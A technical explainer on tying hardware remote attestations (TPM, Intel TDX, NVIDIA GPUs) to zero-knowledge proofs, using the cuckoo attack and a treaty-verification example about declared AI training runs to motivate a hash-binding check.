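# Binding hardware attestation to the statement a cryptographic proof certifies

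## What a hardware attestation says, what a proof says, and the gap between them

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of the software it has loaded. A zero-knowledge proof is data that lets its reader check that a computation gave the claimed result without seeing the secret inputs. The two techniques were developed separately, but both serve people who rely on a program running on a machine that another party controls. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, group both under the name "trusted computers", meaning systems that let an outsider check that an output is the result of a given program on a given input.

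A hardware attestation describes a chip and its software, while a cryptographic proof describes a relation between numbers. Neither format ties the two to the same event, so both checks can succeed even when they concern different things. Binding them means including a shared value that makes this link.

### One attestation, from challenge to verdict

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard vocabulary for remote attestation. An attester is a device that produces evidence about itself, and a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy. Engineers also call the signed evidence an attestation or a quote.

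Its main content is measurements. A measurement is a hash of a piece of software, a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if any bit of the software changes. The older way to collect measurements uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records them and signs them. As the machine starts, each component hashes the next one and sends the result to the TPM before launching it. Asokan and Paverd, in *Remote Attestation*, a tutorial on the subject, give the rule by which the TPM folds these hashes into a register:

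H_new = H(H_old ‖ m), starting from H₀ = 0

Here H is the hash function, m is the new measurement, and ‖ joins two strings. After three components the register holds H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃). Software cannot write to the register directly, so it can reach a given value only by feeding in the same measurements in the same order. A malicious program that loads late can add to the record but cannot erase its own entry.

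A trusted execution environment (TEE) adds isolation to the record. The processor protects an area whose contents the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter. The area is called an enclave when it holds part of one program and a confidential VM when it holds a whole virtual machine. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) create confidential VMs, and NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode extends the protected area to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models.

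Suppose a verifier wants to know what runs inside a TDX virtual machine. It sends the virtual machine a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, as a challenge. Software inside the virtual machine copies the nonce into the report data field, 64 bytes that the software can fill as it likes and that the hardware will sign without interpreting them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* gives a nonce as the typical content; IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft data format, also mentions a public key or the hash of a larger block of data. The hardware then issues a report containing this field and several measurement registers. One register covers the initial configuration and firmware, and others cover the kernel, its command line and similar parts. At this stage only the same physical machine can check the report, because the code that protects its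 integrity depends on a secret key bound to that platform.

Intel's Quoting Enclave turns the local report into one that a remote verifier can check. It runs on the same host, confirms that the report originated there, and signs it with the attestation key. The signed report is called a quote. The verifier has no reason to trust the attestation key on its own, so a chain of certificates backs it. *EnclaveX* (2026), a study of confidential AI on CPUs and GPUs, describes how a second key, belonging to the platform, certifies the attestation key. Intel issues a certificate for the platform's key when the owner registers the machine.

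The verifier now has the quote and reaches its verdict. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide lists the checks it can make:

1. The signature is valid and the certificates lead back to Intel, so a genuine Intel processor produced the quote.
2. The firmware and the other components that the protection depends on are at the required version, which rules out machines with known, repaired flaws.
3. The measurements match the software the verifier expects.
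4. The report data field holds what it should, for instance the nonce just sent.

Intel leaves the choice of checks to the verifier. One that skips the last check can accept a quote that is months old.

GPUs work in much the same way. According to *EnclaveX*, an NVIDIA Hopper GPU derives its attestation key at boot from measurements of its hardware and signs the public half with an identity key embedded in the device. An AI server therefore produces two attestations. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes such a machine, where a remote party verifies a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a separate report from the GPU.

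### What the verdict covers

If every check passes, the verifier knows only that some genuine device loaded this code and signed this value.

Knowing that some genuine device produced an attestation does not tell the verifier which one. Birkholz and colleagues warn against using a manufacturer's certificate alone to decide on access, because a company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop of a given make. The vagueness is partly deliberate. Asokan and Paverd explain that a TPM has one permanent key, certified by its maker, but signs attestations with other, replaceable keys so that two websites cannot compare records and recognise the same user. Some schemes go further and show the verifier only that the signer belongs to a large group. Intel's certificates for data-centre machines are each specific to one platform, so a verifier can tell machines apart, but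 they do not show where a machine is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation does not establish a machine's physical location either.

Allen and colleagues stress that the TEEs in today's servers do not resist an attacker with physical access, because their makers designed them against hostile software and gave up some physical protection for speed. The server's location therefore matters, and the verifier has to assess the building's security separately from the quote.

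A matching nonce proves that the device signed the measurements after the verifier chose the nonce, but the measurements may be older. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have collected them at boot, long before it signed them.

The measurements cover software, not data. Two runs of the same training program on different datasets give identical measurements if the program reads its data after loading, as training programs do. The program could put a hash of the dataset in the report data field, but the hardware signs whatever 64 bytes the field contains. The field is evidence about the data only when the verifier knows from the measurement which program was running, and knows from reading that program that it only writes the hash of data it has actually processed.

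TPM attestation also "covers only the initial loading of software", which Asokan and Paverd list among its drawbacks. A return-oriented attack, for example, strings together fragments of legitimate code already in memory, so every hash stays the same. To detect such attacks, researchers have built a system that hashes the path a program takes as it runs, but the prototype the tutorial describes is a small single-purpose program on a Raspberry Pi 2, much smaller in scale than a training cluster. A verifier can also request new attestations at intervals, but Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, an IETF draft still in progress, concedes that this narrows the gap between check and use and cannot close it.

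### What a proof establishes

A proof system starts from a relation, a rule that determines which secret data support which public claim. The public claim is the statement x, and the secret data are the witness w. The values in x that the verifier sees are the public inputs. In the simplest case that Allen and colleagues give, x = (u, y) and the claim is that y = f(u) for some fixed function f. If f also depends on something secret, such as the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training adjusts), those go into the witness. The prover computes a proof π from x and w, and the verifier checks the proof using only x and π, with far less work than repeating the computation.

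Soundness means that a prover with realistic computing power has at most a negligible probability of getting a proof of a false statement accepted. A system is zero-knowledge if π reveals nothing about w beyond the truth of the statement.

Public claims about secret data need one more tool. A commitment is a short value that fixes the data without revealing them. One common form is

c = H(data ‖ r)

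where r is a random string that stops anyone from testing guesses at the data against c. Whoever publishes c cannot later open it to other data, because that would take two inputs with the same hash, and for a good hash function nobody can find such a pair. A model's owner can thus publish a commitment to the weights once and afterwards prove, for each answer the model gives, that the weights behind c produced it.

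Commitments also show why plain soundness is too weak. There are far more possible inputs than hash values, so practically any c is the hash of some data, and a verifier learns nothing from a sound proof that such data exist. The verifier wants to know that the prover holds the data. Knowledge soundness guarantees this, because an efficient procedure could in principle extract a valid witness from any prover that convinces the verifier. Together with the commitment, this means that the prover had one particular dataset and that the claimed relation holds for it.

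A proof guarantees only that the relation holds. Anyone who holds the witness can compute the proof on any hardware, in any country, and a third party can copy it and pass it on. Unless the public inputs include a fresh challenge, a verifier cannot tell from the proof whether the prover made it yesterday or last year. The proof also does not connect the committed data to any event outside the mathematics. If a company trains the model it cares about on one dataset and runs a second training on another for show, the proof for the second run is still valid.

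### Why a verifier might want both

Confidential GPUs add protection but slow AI workloads. Allen and colleagues report a slowdown of under 7 percent when running a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Asad and Grunseid, both at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with and without protection on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The overhead was about 1 to 3 percent for running well-configured models and 10 to 13 percent for training, while careless configurations lost 30 to 40 percent of performance. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes.

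Proofs take much longer to produce. The survey by Allen and colleagues cites a benchmark by Modulus Labs, a firm that builds such proofs, in which proving a single pass through a simple network of about 18 million parameters took on the order of a minute. According to the survey, this is several orders of magnitude short of what the largest language models would need. Training would require still more proving because it adds backward passes and many repetitions.

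The extra computation a proof requires removes the need to trust the chip. A proof rests on the hardness of certain mathematical problems. An attestation depends on the manufacturer's honesty, the secrecy of the keys inside the device and the absence of leaks around the protected area, and any of these can fail. Allen and colleagues observe that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake environment, and that nothing in the protocol would prevent it. The security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examined NVIDIA's GPU protection and found bookkeeping data and timing signals exposed in unprotected shared memory, enough in some cases to allow interference with operations. Even an honest manufacturer is a problem between rival states, because it is probably subject to the law of one of them.

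A proof and an attestation each cover some of what the other leaves open. The proved arithmetic remains valid even if someone has broken the chip. The attestation can identify the kind of device and the software it ran, and it can cover parts of a computation that would take too much compute to prove. This assumes that both describe the same computation.

### A verifier who accepts too much

In this example, two states have agreed on limits to the training of AI models. State A declares one training run in one data centre. State B wants to check the declaration, but A will not show its data or its weights. We assume that A has a proof system that can handle the run.

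B sends a nonce n. A returns a quote, signed by a chip, that contains a measurement m and a report data field d. A also sends a proof π for the statement x = (p, c_D, c_0, c_T), where p is the training program with all its settings, and c_D, c_0 and c_T are commitments to the training data, the starting weights and the final weights. The statement is that p, applied to the committed data and starting weights, produces the committed final weights. The witness consists of the data, both sets of weights and the random strings used in the commitments.

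B checks that the quote's certificates lead to the manufacturer, the signature is valid, m is the measurement of the approved training software, and d equals n. B then checks the proof by running the verification procedure on x and π. All the checks pass, so B accepts.

Yet the two checks have no value in common. The first involves m, d and n, the second p, the three commitments and π. Even the approved software behind m and the program p are the same only if someone has established that they are. Any quote that passes the first check can stand beside any proof that passes the second, and A can exploit this without forging a signature or proving anything false. It has three ways to do so:

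- **Wrong machine.** A passes B's nonce to a genuine chip in another building and returns that chip's quote (a relay attack), so B believes that the approved software is running in the declared data centre when something else is.
- **Wrong connection.** B opens an encrypted connection to what it takes for the attested environment, but the connection ends in an ordinary server that shows B a valid quote from elsewhere, so unattested software handles everything B sends and receives.
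- **Wrong data.** The attested chip trains on one dataset and A computes the proof over another, so B takes the harmless run in the proof for the run on the chip.

Standards writers have taken up the first two mismatches. Birkholz and colleagues require that evidence be tied to the environment it describes, so that nobody can trick a verifier with claims from a different and perhaps more trustworthy one. Mihalcea's draft calls for a cryptographic binding between the attestation and the particular secure connection. It also calls for a binding to the identifier that the infrastructure provider gave the machine, to guard against diversion attacks, in which an attacker steers a client to a different attested machine from the one it meant to reach. Its goals don't cover the third mismatch, because the draft deals with connections and involves no proofs. Constructions that join an attestation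 to a proof have to add that link themselves, usually through the report data field, which in B's exchange held only a nonce.

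## The cuckoo attack: why a genuine attestation can come from the wrong machine

In the example, state A could pass B's nonce to a chip in another building and return that chip's quote. Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, described the same attack against the owner of an ordinary PC. He called it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own, and wrote the victim's reasoning in formal logic to find the step that fails.

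### How the attack works

Alice wants to know whether the computer in front of her is safe enough to enter her password. She carries a small device that she trusts, such as a USB fob, which sends the challenge and checks the answer. She also trusts that nobody has tampered with the computer's hardware. She does not know what software the computer runs, and malware has infected it. The computer contains a TPM, which Parno labels TPM_L for "local". The attacker has his own machine, M, which contains another TPM, TPM_M.

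1. Alice's device sends a nonce, intended for TPM_L.
2. The malware intercepts the nonce and forwards it to M.
3. M has loaded only approved software, so TPM_M signs the nonce together with a flawless set of measurements.
4. The malware returns this attestation to Alice's device, along with the manufacturer's certificate for TPM_M.
5. The device finds the certificate, the signature, the nonce and the measurements in order. Alice types her password, and the malware copies it.

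The certificate is genuine because TPM_M is a genuine TPM, but it shows only that the key belongs to some TPM. Alice has no independent way to learn which key belongs to hers. According to Parno, neither the TPM specifications nor the academic literature had dealt with this problem. Both assumed that the user already had the right public key.

It would not help Alice to encrypt her password so that only the attested TPM could release it. That TPM belongs to the attacker, and to save cost its designers protected it only against software attacks, with no guarantee against someone who can open the case. If the TPM uses a group signature scheme that hides which TPM signed, Alice could not detect the substitution even with a list of the right keys.

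### Six axioms and a contradiction

Parno's model consists of six axioms, which hold for every person p, TPM t and computer c:

1. TrustedPerson(p) ∧ SaysSecure(p, c) → PhysSecure(c). If Alice trusts a person who vouches for a computer's physical security, the computer is physically secure.
2. On(t, c) ∧ ¬PhysSecure(c) → ¬TrustedT(t). A TPM in a physically insecure computer is untrusted.
3. On(t, c) ∧ PhysSecure(c) → TrustedT(t). A TPM in a physically secure computer is trusted.
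4. On(t, c) ∧ TrustedT(t) → TrustedC(c). A computer that contains a trusted TPM is trusted.
5. On(t, c) ∧ ¬TrustedT(t) → ¬TrustedC(c). A computer that contains an untrusted TPM is untrusted.
6. CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c). If a computer reports that it contains a certain TPM, then it does.

He then adds five assumptions about the scene above, with C for Alice's computer, and derives the following:

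| Line | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TrustedPerson(Alice) | Assumption: Alice trusts herself |
| 2 | SaysSecure(Alice, C) | Assumption: Alice vouches for her computer's hardware |
| 3 | PhysSecure(C) | Axiom 1, lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | CompSaysOn(C, TPM_M) | Assumption: the malware makes C report the attacker's TPM |
| 5 | On(TPM_M, C) | Axiom 6, line 4 |
| 6 | TrustedT(TPM_M) | Axiom 3, lines 3 and 5 |
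| 7 | TrustedC(C) | Axiom 4, lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | On(TPM_M, M) | Assumption: TPM_M is in the attacker's machine |
| 9 | ¬PhysSecure(M) | Assumption: the attacker can tamper with M |
| 10 | ¬TrustedT(TPM_M) | Axiom 2, lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ¬TrustedC(C) | Axiom 5, lines 5 and 10 |
| 12 | Contradiction | Lines 7 and 11 |

By this derivation, Alice's computer is both trusted and untrusted. Alice would notice nothing wrong, because she does not know the facts about the attacker in lines 8 and 9. She can reason only as far as line 7, so she types her password.

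Both halves of the contradiction depend on line 5, which places the attacker's TPM inside Alice's computer, and line 5 rests on axiom 6 alone. Under that axiom, Alice accepts the computer's claim about which TPM it contains, even though the computer's honesty is in question. Parno regards the other five axioms as fundamental to the problem, but he cannot simply delete axiom 6, because without it Alice could not conclude that any TPM is in her computer.

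The logic misses one version of the attack. It has no rule that a TPM can be in only one computer, so lines 5 and 8 do not conflict, and the logic reaches a contradiction only because M is physically insecure. Suppose the malware instead forwards the nonce to a physically secure machine with an honest owner, which answers challenges from anyone. Line 9 then becomes PhysSecure(M), TPM_M counts as trusted, and the axioms lead to line 7 without a contradiction, even though Alice's computer is still infected. State B could well face this version, since the chip that A uses as a stand-in may itself be secure.

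"Trusted" also has a narrow sense here. The predicates do not describe software, so axiom 4 can only mean that a trusted TPM reports reliably on its computer. If TPM_L answered the challenge, Alice would still have to find the malware in the measurements and decide to withhold her password.

### Why unplugging the network does not help

Parno considers cutting the connection to M with a fob that plugs into the network socket and jams the wireless signal. The malware would then have to either refuse to answer or let TPM_L answer and be exposed.

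None of the axioms involves a network, so the attack does not need a live relay to TPM_M. Line 4 requires only that the malware can pass off TPM_M as the local chip. An attacker who holds TPM_M can extract its private key in advance and build it into the malware, along with TPM_M's certificate and a list of approved measurements. The malware can then sign any nonce locally. Timing the response does not expose this, because no distant chip is involved. Parno thought timing was hopeless even against a live relay, because TPMs took half a second or more to sign.

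The live-forwarding version of the attack requires a connection to a second genuine chip, which can remain intact. The offline-emulation version requires a physical attack on one chip to extract its key, after which the attacker can put the same identity on any number of machines. Isolating a data centre from the outside world therefore stops a machine inside from forwarding challenges to a chip elsewhere, but not from using an extracted key.

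### Pinning down the chip

If the axioms are to stay, one could drop the assumption that malware is present, but this is circular, since Alice consulted the TPM to find out about malware. Parno instead replaces axiom 6 with a version that does not depend on the computer's software. Either of these would do:

HwSaysOn(t, c) → On(t, c)

TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c)

The first relies on a wired connection to the TPM, the second on a trusted person who states which TPM is in which computer. Malware can produce neither, so the derivation stops before line 5. With the right public key in hand, Alice's device would reject a signature by TPM_M, and forwarding the nonce would gain the attacker nothing. Parno goes through the practical ways to get there:

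| Remedy | How Alice reaches or recognises the right TPM | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New port wired to the TPM | Her device talks to the chip with no software in between | Manufacturers must agree on a new connector |
| Existing USB or Firewire port | Her device uses a port the computer already has | Software controls the route to the TPM, so malware can redirect it |
| Hardware button | It starts a signed program that connects her device to the TPM | She must press it before she plugs in the device |
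| Barcode on the case | Her phone reads a hash of the platform's identity | An attacker can cover or replace the label, and the phone may be compromised |
| Letters and digits on the case | She types the same hash into a fob | She must type a long string correctly |
| Trusted start-up firmware | It displays the identity after a restart | Many motherboards do not protect their firmware |
| Certificate from a third party | It names the machine that holds the TPM | The third party must first identify the TPM by one of the other methods |

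Parno considered the new port the most secure option because it gives the user almost no chance to make a mistake and doesn't depend on a secret. He doubted that the industry would build it, so he recommended the printed letters and digits for practical use. He was not satisfied with any of the remedies and left the problem open.

His ranking assumes a careful owner at her own machine. In a data centre that the other side controls, a printed label is weak evidence, because A can print labels and move cases. The wired port is still strong evidence, but only for an inspector who is in the room and can see where the wire leads. The third-party certificate is best suited to remote checking by B, but its reliability then depends entirely on how carefully the certifier matched the chip to the building.

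### Attested computation as a game

Cryptographers later assumed that the hardware worked and asked what a verifier may conclude from its signature. In *Foundations of Hardware-Based Attested Computation and Application to SGX*, Barbosa, Portela and colleagues (2016) defined attested computation, a key exchange built on it, and secure outsourcing built on both. SGX is Intel's earlier enclave technology. One obstacle they name is that when a user communicates with one particular running copy of a program she has sent elsewhere, it is unclear who the other party is.

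*A Cryptographic Treatment of Software Guard Extensions* (2015), a talk on the same work, reduces security to two conditions. The program P could have produced the verifier's record of inputs and outputs, and some isolated environment running the compiled program P* has the same record.

The phrase "there must exist" becomes precise in the follow-up by Portela, Barbosa and colleagues (2017), *Secure Multiparty Computation from SGX*, which extends the definition to several users of one enclave. It marks each input with a label to show whose it is. For a single user, the game between an adversary and a verifier goes as follows:

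1. A machine generates its signing key, and the verifier receives the public half.
2. The adversary chooses a program P. The verifier compiles it into P*, which computes the same results and also keeps a record of its inputs and outputs.
3. The adversary may load any program on the machine and run it on any input. It then gives the verifier a series of inputs with claimed, signed outputs.
4. If the verifier rejects any of them, the adversary loses.
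5. Otherwise the verifier holds a record T = (i₁, o₁, …, iₙ, oₙ). The adversary wins if no copy of P* on the machine has a history that begins with T.

In the construction, the hardware authenticates the code of P* together with the full list of inputs and outputs so far, and a special enclave turns this into a signature, much as Intel's Quoting Enclave does. A counter on each message would not be enough, because the adversary could run several copies of P* and splice their outputs into a conversation that no single copy had. Portela and colleagues prove that any adversary wins with at most negligible probability, provided nobody can forge the signature or the authentication code the hardware uses internally.

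The theorem deliberately lets the adversary withhold outputs, so the verifier's record need only match the beginning of the real one. It also allows several copies of P to share the same history if P makes no random choices, which the definition does not count as an attack.

Portela and colleagues read their result as a guarantee that a specific remote machine runs at least one copy of the program. The word "specific" is justified only by step 1, where the verifier receives that machine's public key by some outside means, such as a public-key infrastructure. The definition therefore assumes that the verifier already knows the machine's key, which Alice did not. It also assumes that the adversary cannot corrupt the machine. If the verifier has only a manufacturer's root key, which certifies every chip the company has sold, it can conclude only that a matching copy of P* exists on one of those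 chips.

A user who agrees on a key with the attested program can recognise the same running copy in every later message, so nobody can swap in a different one partway through the conversation. But the key exchange does not stop an attacker who chooses the machine before the exchange begins.

### One signing key for every processor

Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017), in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, model all the attesting processors in the world at once. They describe an ideal functionality, an imaginary trusted party that behaves exactly as the hardware is supposed to, and then prove theorems about protocols that use it. They call it G_att. It has a registry of platforms that own a processor, and it works like this:

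- At the start, G_att generates a manufacturer's key pair, mpk (public) and msk (secret), and gives mpk to anyone who asks.
- When a registered platform installs a program prog for session idx, G_att picks a random identifier eid for the new enclave and returns it.
- When the platform sends the enclave an input, G_att runs prog on that input and on the memory left over from earlier calls. It returns the output outp with an attestation:

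σ = Sig_msk(idx, eid, prog, outp)

The signature thus covers the session identifier, the enclave's identifier eid, the program and its output. G_att stores each enclave's memory under both eid and the platform that installed it, but it leaves the platform out of what it signs. Pass and colleagues chose this to match SGX, whose attestations show that some genuine processor signed without revealing which. Because eid is random, a verifier can use it to recognise the same enclave again but not to learn where the enclave is. The session identifier is only as trustworthy as the party that supplies it, because G_att checks it for honest parties but lets dishonest ones choose any value.

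In this model, the cuckoo attack requires nothing beyond normal operation, because a chip in the declared data centre and a chip in another building produce equally valid attestations for the same session and program.

One of the paper's main results depends on this. Pass and colleagues show that two parties who both have processors can compute a joint result without revealing their inputs, and that the protocol remains secure when other protocols run alongside it. To prove that an honest party's messages reveal nothing about its input, they construct a simulator that imitates those messages without knowing the input. The messages must carry attestations, which the simulator cannot forge, so it runs the honest party's enclave on the adversary's own processor. This works because nobody can tell which processor signed. If attestations named the platform, this step would fail and the protocol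 would no longer be secure, because a dishonest party could show outsiders a signature that proves the other took part.

State B has no attesting processor in this exchange; only State A does. Pass and colleagues prove that if even one party lacks such a processor, no protocol gives this strong form of security for general computations without some further trusted setup. One key pair serves every application, so an attestation from one protocol remains valid outside it. A party without a processor could not have produced the attestation alone, so showing it to others proves that some registered platform took part, but not which one.

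To get around this, they add a trusted authority that publishes a common reference string and can issue each party an identity key, which honest parties never request. The server then sends, in place of its attestation, a proof that it holds either a valid attestation on the message or the recipient's identity key. The recipient knows that nobody has its identity key, so it can conclude that the attestation exists, but an outsider can't. This is a simple example of a proof about an attestation, though the recipient learns no more about the machine from it than from the attestation itself. Pass and colleagues note that the protocol is easy to adapt to attestations that name the platform, and B would need that version.

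Their remaining theorems do not identify the machine either:

- A client can hand a server a program whose code and memory stay hidden, such as a hospital database that stops answering once its privacy budget is spent. Any registered processor can run it, because the model treats them all as equally secure.
- If both parties' processors have trusted clocks, neither party can run off with the result. When one learns it in round r, the other learns it by round 2r. With a clock on one side only, this is impossible in general, although a fair coin toss still works. The clocks control when an enclave releases a result and do not measure how far away it is.
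- Two parties with processors can make binding commitments even if their enclaves leak all internal data, as long as the signing key stays secret.

### What state B can do about it

In Parno's terms, B has accepted CompSaysOn, meaning that it took A's word that the chip behind the quote is in the declared data centre. B also lacks the fact that Alice started from, since nobody B trusts has vouched for the hardware. B needs evidence of the chip's location that doesn't depend on A's word, and it needs someone it trusts to vouch for the hardware.

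During a visit, an inspector could list the identity of every attesting chip in the data centre, check that the machines are intact and seal them. Afterwards, B would accept a quote only if its certificates identify a platform on the list. A chip in another building would fail this check even if it ran the approved software. Current hardware allows the check because Intel's certificates distinguish between platforms. The check corresponds to the variant by Pass and colleagues in which the signature covers the platform's identity.

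The list works only while the chips stay where the inspector saw them and the keys stay inside the chips. It also does not cover unlisted machines. A could let a listed chip load the approved training software and answer B's challenges while unlisted hardware in the next room does the real training. The quote would come from the right building and describe that chip correctly, and B's only mistake would be believing that the declared run took place on it. Identifying the chip cannot fix this, because B also needs to know what data the chip handled.

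### The assumption on which the models disagree

Parno's argument applies wherever a verifier relies on a machine's own report of which attestation key it contains, so it covers TDX servers and GPUs as well as TPMs. The cryptographic theorems are also general, because they cover every adversary with realistic computing power.

Parno's axioms and G_att differ in what they assume about someone with physical access to a chip. Parno's second axiom treats every such chip as untrusted. In G_att, the adversary can run programs on its own processors, but no operation reveals msk. The model uses this one key for all processors, so a single leak would make every attestation in it worthless. Because some designs are closed-source, Pass and colleagues do not claim that any existing processor behaves like G_att, and they leave it to each processor's makers to state which attackers it withstands.

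Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues address part of that gap in *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*. They note that platforms such as Intel SGX and MIT's Sanctum processor lacked formal guarantees, and they propose a method for verifying them against an idealised enclave platform with an adversary whose powers can be varied. This method can show that a design keeps its secrets from the adversary in the model, but the engineer still has to choose that adversary.

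The choice is uncomfortable for B because A owns the chips and the building and can take as much time as it likes. If A can extract a key from one listed chip, it can sign quotes for any software on any machine, and B's list of identities would make those quotes more credible. Laboratory tests would be needed to find out whether a state could do this to current hardware, and at what cost.

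## How to tie an attestation and a proof to the same data

Even with a list of inspected chips, state B cannot tell from a quote which data a chip processed. A proof about the declared dataset does not show this either, because state A can compute the proof from data the chip never processed. B can rule out this input substitution by requiring the quote and the proof to refer to the same commitment.

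### A valid proof about the wrong dataset

B's procedure so far amounts to this:

accept if QuoteOK(q, m, n) and Verify(vk, x, π)

QuoteOK stands for B's checks on the quote q in the earlier example, including that the measurement is the approved m and that the report data field equals the nonce n. Verify is the proof system's verification algorithm. It takes the statement x, the proof π and a verification key vk, a public value that encodes the relation the proof is about.

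Let D be the dataset that A wants to conceal and D′ a harmless one. A trains on D with the approved software on the attested chip, and the chip signs n. On other hardware, A runs the same program p on D′, commits to the data and the resulting weights, and computes a proof π′ of the statement x′ = (p, c_D′, c_0, c_T′). B then receives these values, which are invented and shortened to four digits:

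| Field | Value | What B compares it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement m | a07c | List of approved software | Match |
| Report data field d | 5e91 | The nonce B sent | Match |
| Program p | 61fb | The declared program | Match |
| Commitment to the data | 44be | Nothing | No check |
| Commitment to the starting weights | 19a6 | Nothing | No check |
| Commitment to the final weights | 7b05 | Nothing | No check |
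| Proof π′ | | Verify, with the values above | Valid |

The commitment to the chip's real dataset would be 8f20, but that value never appears in the exchange, and B accepts. A has not forged a signature, and x′ is true, so the proof system is still sound.

*ADSNARK*, by Backes, Barbosa and colleagues, studies the same problem without an attested computer. The trusted source can be a device such as an electricity meter, which signs its readings and gives them to the customer. The customer then proves to the supplier that the bill is correct without revealing the readings. The proof must hold for the readings the meter signed, because it is no use to the supplier to learn that some set of readings would produce the bill. The paper's definition of security includes this requirement. An attested program can take the place of the meter.

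Two proofs can likewise refer to different data. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, note that a proof of training shows only that a model trained in the stated way exists. Someone who uses the model through a company's server also needs evidence that the answers came from that model and not a cheaper one. They propose that each proof take in the commitments from the previous step, check them, and output new ones for the next step.

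### The bound check

B can apply the same idea to the quote. The attested software now fills the report data field with

d = H(tag ‖ s ‖ H(vk) ‖ x)

where s identifies the session (in the example, s is B's nonce n) and x = (p, c_D, c_0, c_T) contains the commitment to the data. B accepts only if all of the following hold:

1. The quote passes the checks on its certificates, signature, firmware and measurement.
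2. B computes H(tag ‖ s ‖ H(vk) ‖ x) from the values in its possession and gets d.
3. Verify(vk, x, π) accepts, with the same vk and x as in step 2.

The report data field on any current platform can hold a SHA-384 hash, which is 48 bytes long. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for confidential VMs, AMD's field has 64 bytes, and the standard way to fit in a longer list of claims is to put a hash of the list in the field and send the list alongside the report.

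Each component of the hash prevents a different kind of reuse. The tag is a fixed label, such as "train-v1", that identifies the signature's purpose. A chip signs with one key for many applications, so without a tag A might reuse a value that the software had signed for another purpose. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which describes a design for running an AI model on several parties' private inputs, uses separate labels for attestations of inputs and results. The session value prevents reuse of an old quote, as the bare nonce did before.

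The hash of the verification key vk determines which relation the proof is about. B must take vk from its own records, because the quote shows only which key the software specified, and A could supply a key for a relation that any data satisfy. *Trustworthy Pre-Processing of Sensor Data in Data On-chaining Workflows* (2021), which uses proofs to process sensor readings for a blockchain, describes a verifier that takes the proof, the verification key and the public inputs, and accepts only if the program and the public inputs are the right ones.

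The encoding also matters. If the software joins strings of varying length directly, "cap1" followed by version "2" gives the same characters as "cap" followed by version "12". Using fixed-length items or putting each item's length in front of it prevents this.

Now A tries the same trick. The approved software computes the commitments from the data in its own memory, so the chip signs

H("train-v1", 5e91, 31d4, 61fb, 8f20, 19a6, e3d7) = c6f1

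where 31d4 is the hash of vk and e3d7 the commitment to the weights from the run on D. A sends B the statement about D′, as before. B computes

H("train-v1", 5e91, 31d4, 61fb, 44be, 19a6, 7b05) = 0d92

and rejects, because 0d92 is not c6f1. A could send the statement with 8f20 and e3d7 instead, but would then need a proof for it. A can compute that proof only from D, the dataset that the chip handled.

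Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a check of this kind for AI programs that handle private data on someone's behalf. In the main example, one such program proves to another that a client's order stays under a limit of 10 million dollars without revealing the amount. The attested prover puts

SHA-384(C_v ‖ predicate_id ‖ version ‖ nonce ‖ action_ref)

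in the report data field. C_v is the commitment to the amount, the next two items name the rule, and the last identifies the order. The system ran against a mock attestation authority whose signing key anyone can derive. The tests therefore show that the steps fit together and that the verifier rejects mismatched pieces, but they are no evidence of resistance to an attacker who controls the machine.

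### Four ways the check can fail

The bound check is meant to guarantee that a genuine chip ran the approved software on some data D in session s, and that the witness behind π contains the same D. If B accepts when this is false, one of four things has happened.

1. No chip running software m ever asked for a signature on d. A has forged a quote.
2. The approved software did request the signature, but on a different tag, session, key or statement from those B hashed. A has found two inputs with the same hash.
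3. The software signed exactly B's values, but A holds no valid witness for x. A has broken knowledge soundness.
4. A holds a valid witness, but it contains a dataset D′ that differs from the D in the chip's memory. Both open c_D, so A has opened one commitment in two ways.

If none of these has happened, the datasets are the same. A's chance of success is therefore at most the sum of the four chances:

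Pr[A succeeds] ≤ ε_quote + ε_hash + ε_extract + ε_open

The same argument covers the commitments to the starting and final weights. It is a sketch, but its parts are standard. Backes and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a source that signs data. They define two kinds of cheating: an accepted proof that uses a value the source never signed, and an accepted proof of a claim that is false for the values it did sign. They extract the witness from the cheating prover and show that the prover either forged a signature or broke the proof system.

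The term ε_hash is the least worrying, since nobody knows how to find collisions in SHA-384. The forged-quote term covers the signatures on the quote and on every certificate above it. The knowledge-soundness term depends on less familiar assumptions. Cryptographers prefer falsifiable assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring, which an opponent could refute by publicly winning a well-defined game. *On Black-Box Knowledge-Sound Commit-And-Prove SNARKs* cites a proof that, at least in the non-adaptive setting, falsifiable assumptions cannot establish knowledge soundness for short proofs of general statements. Backes and colleagues accordingly rely on one assumption that is not falsifiable. Some proof systems avoid this by treating a hash function as perfectly random, which is itself an idealisation.

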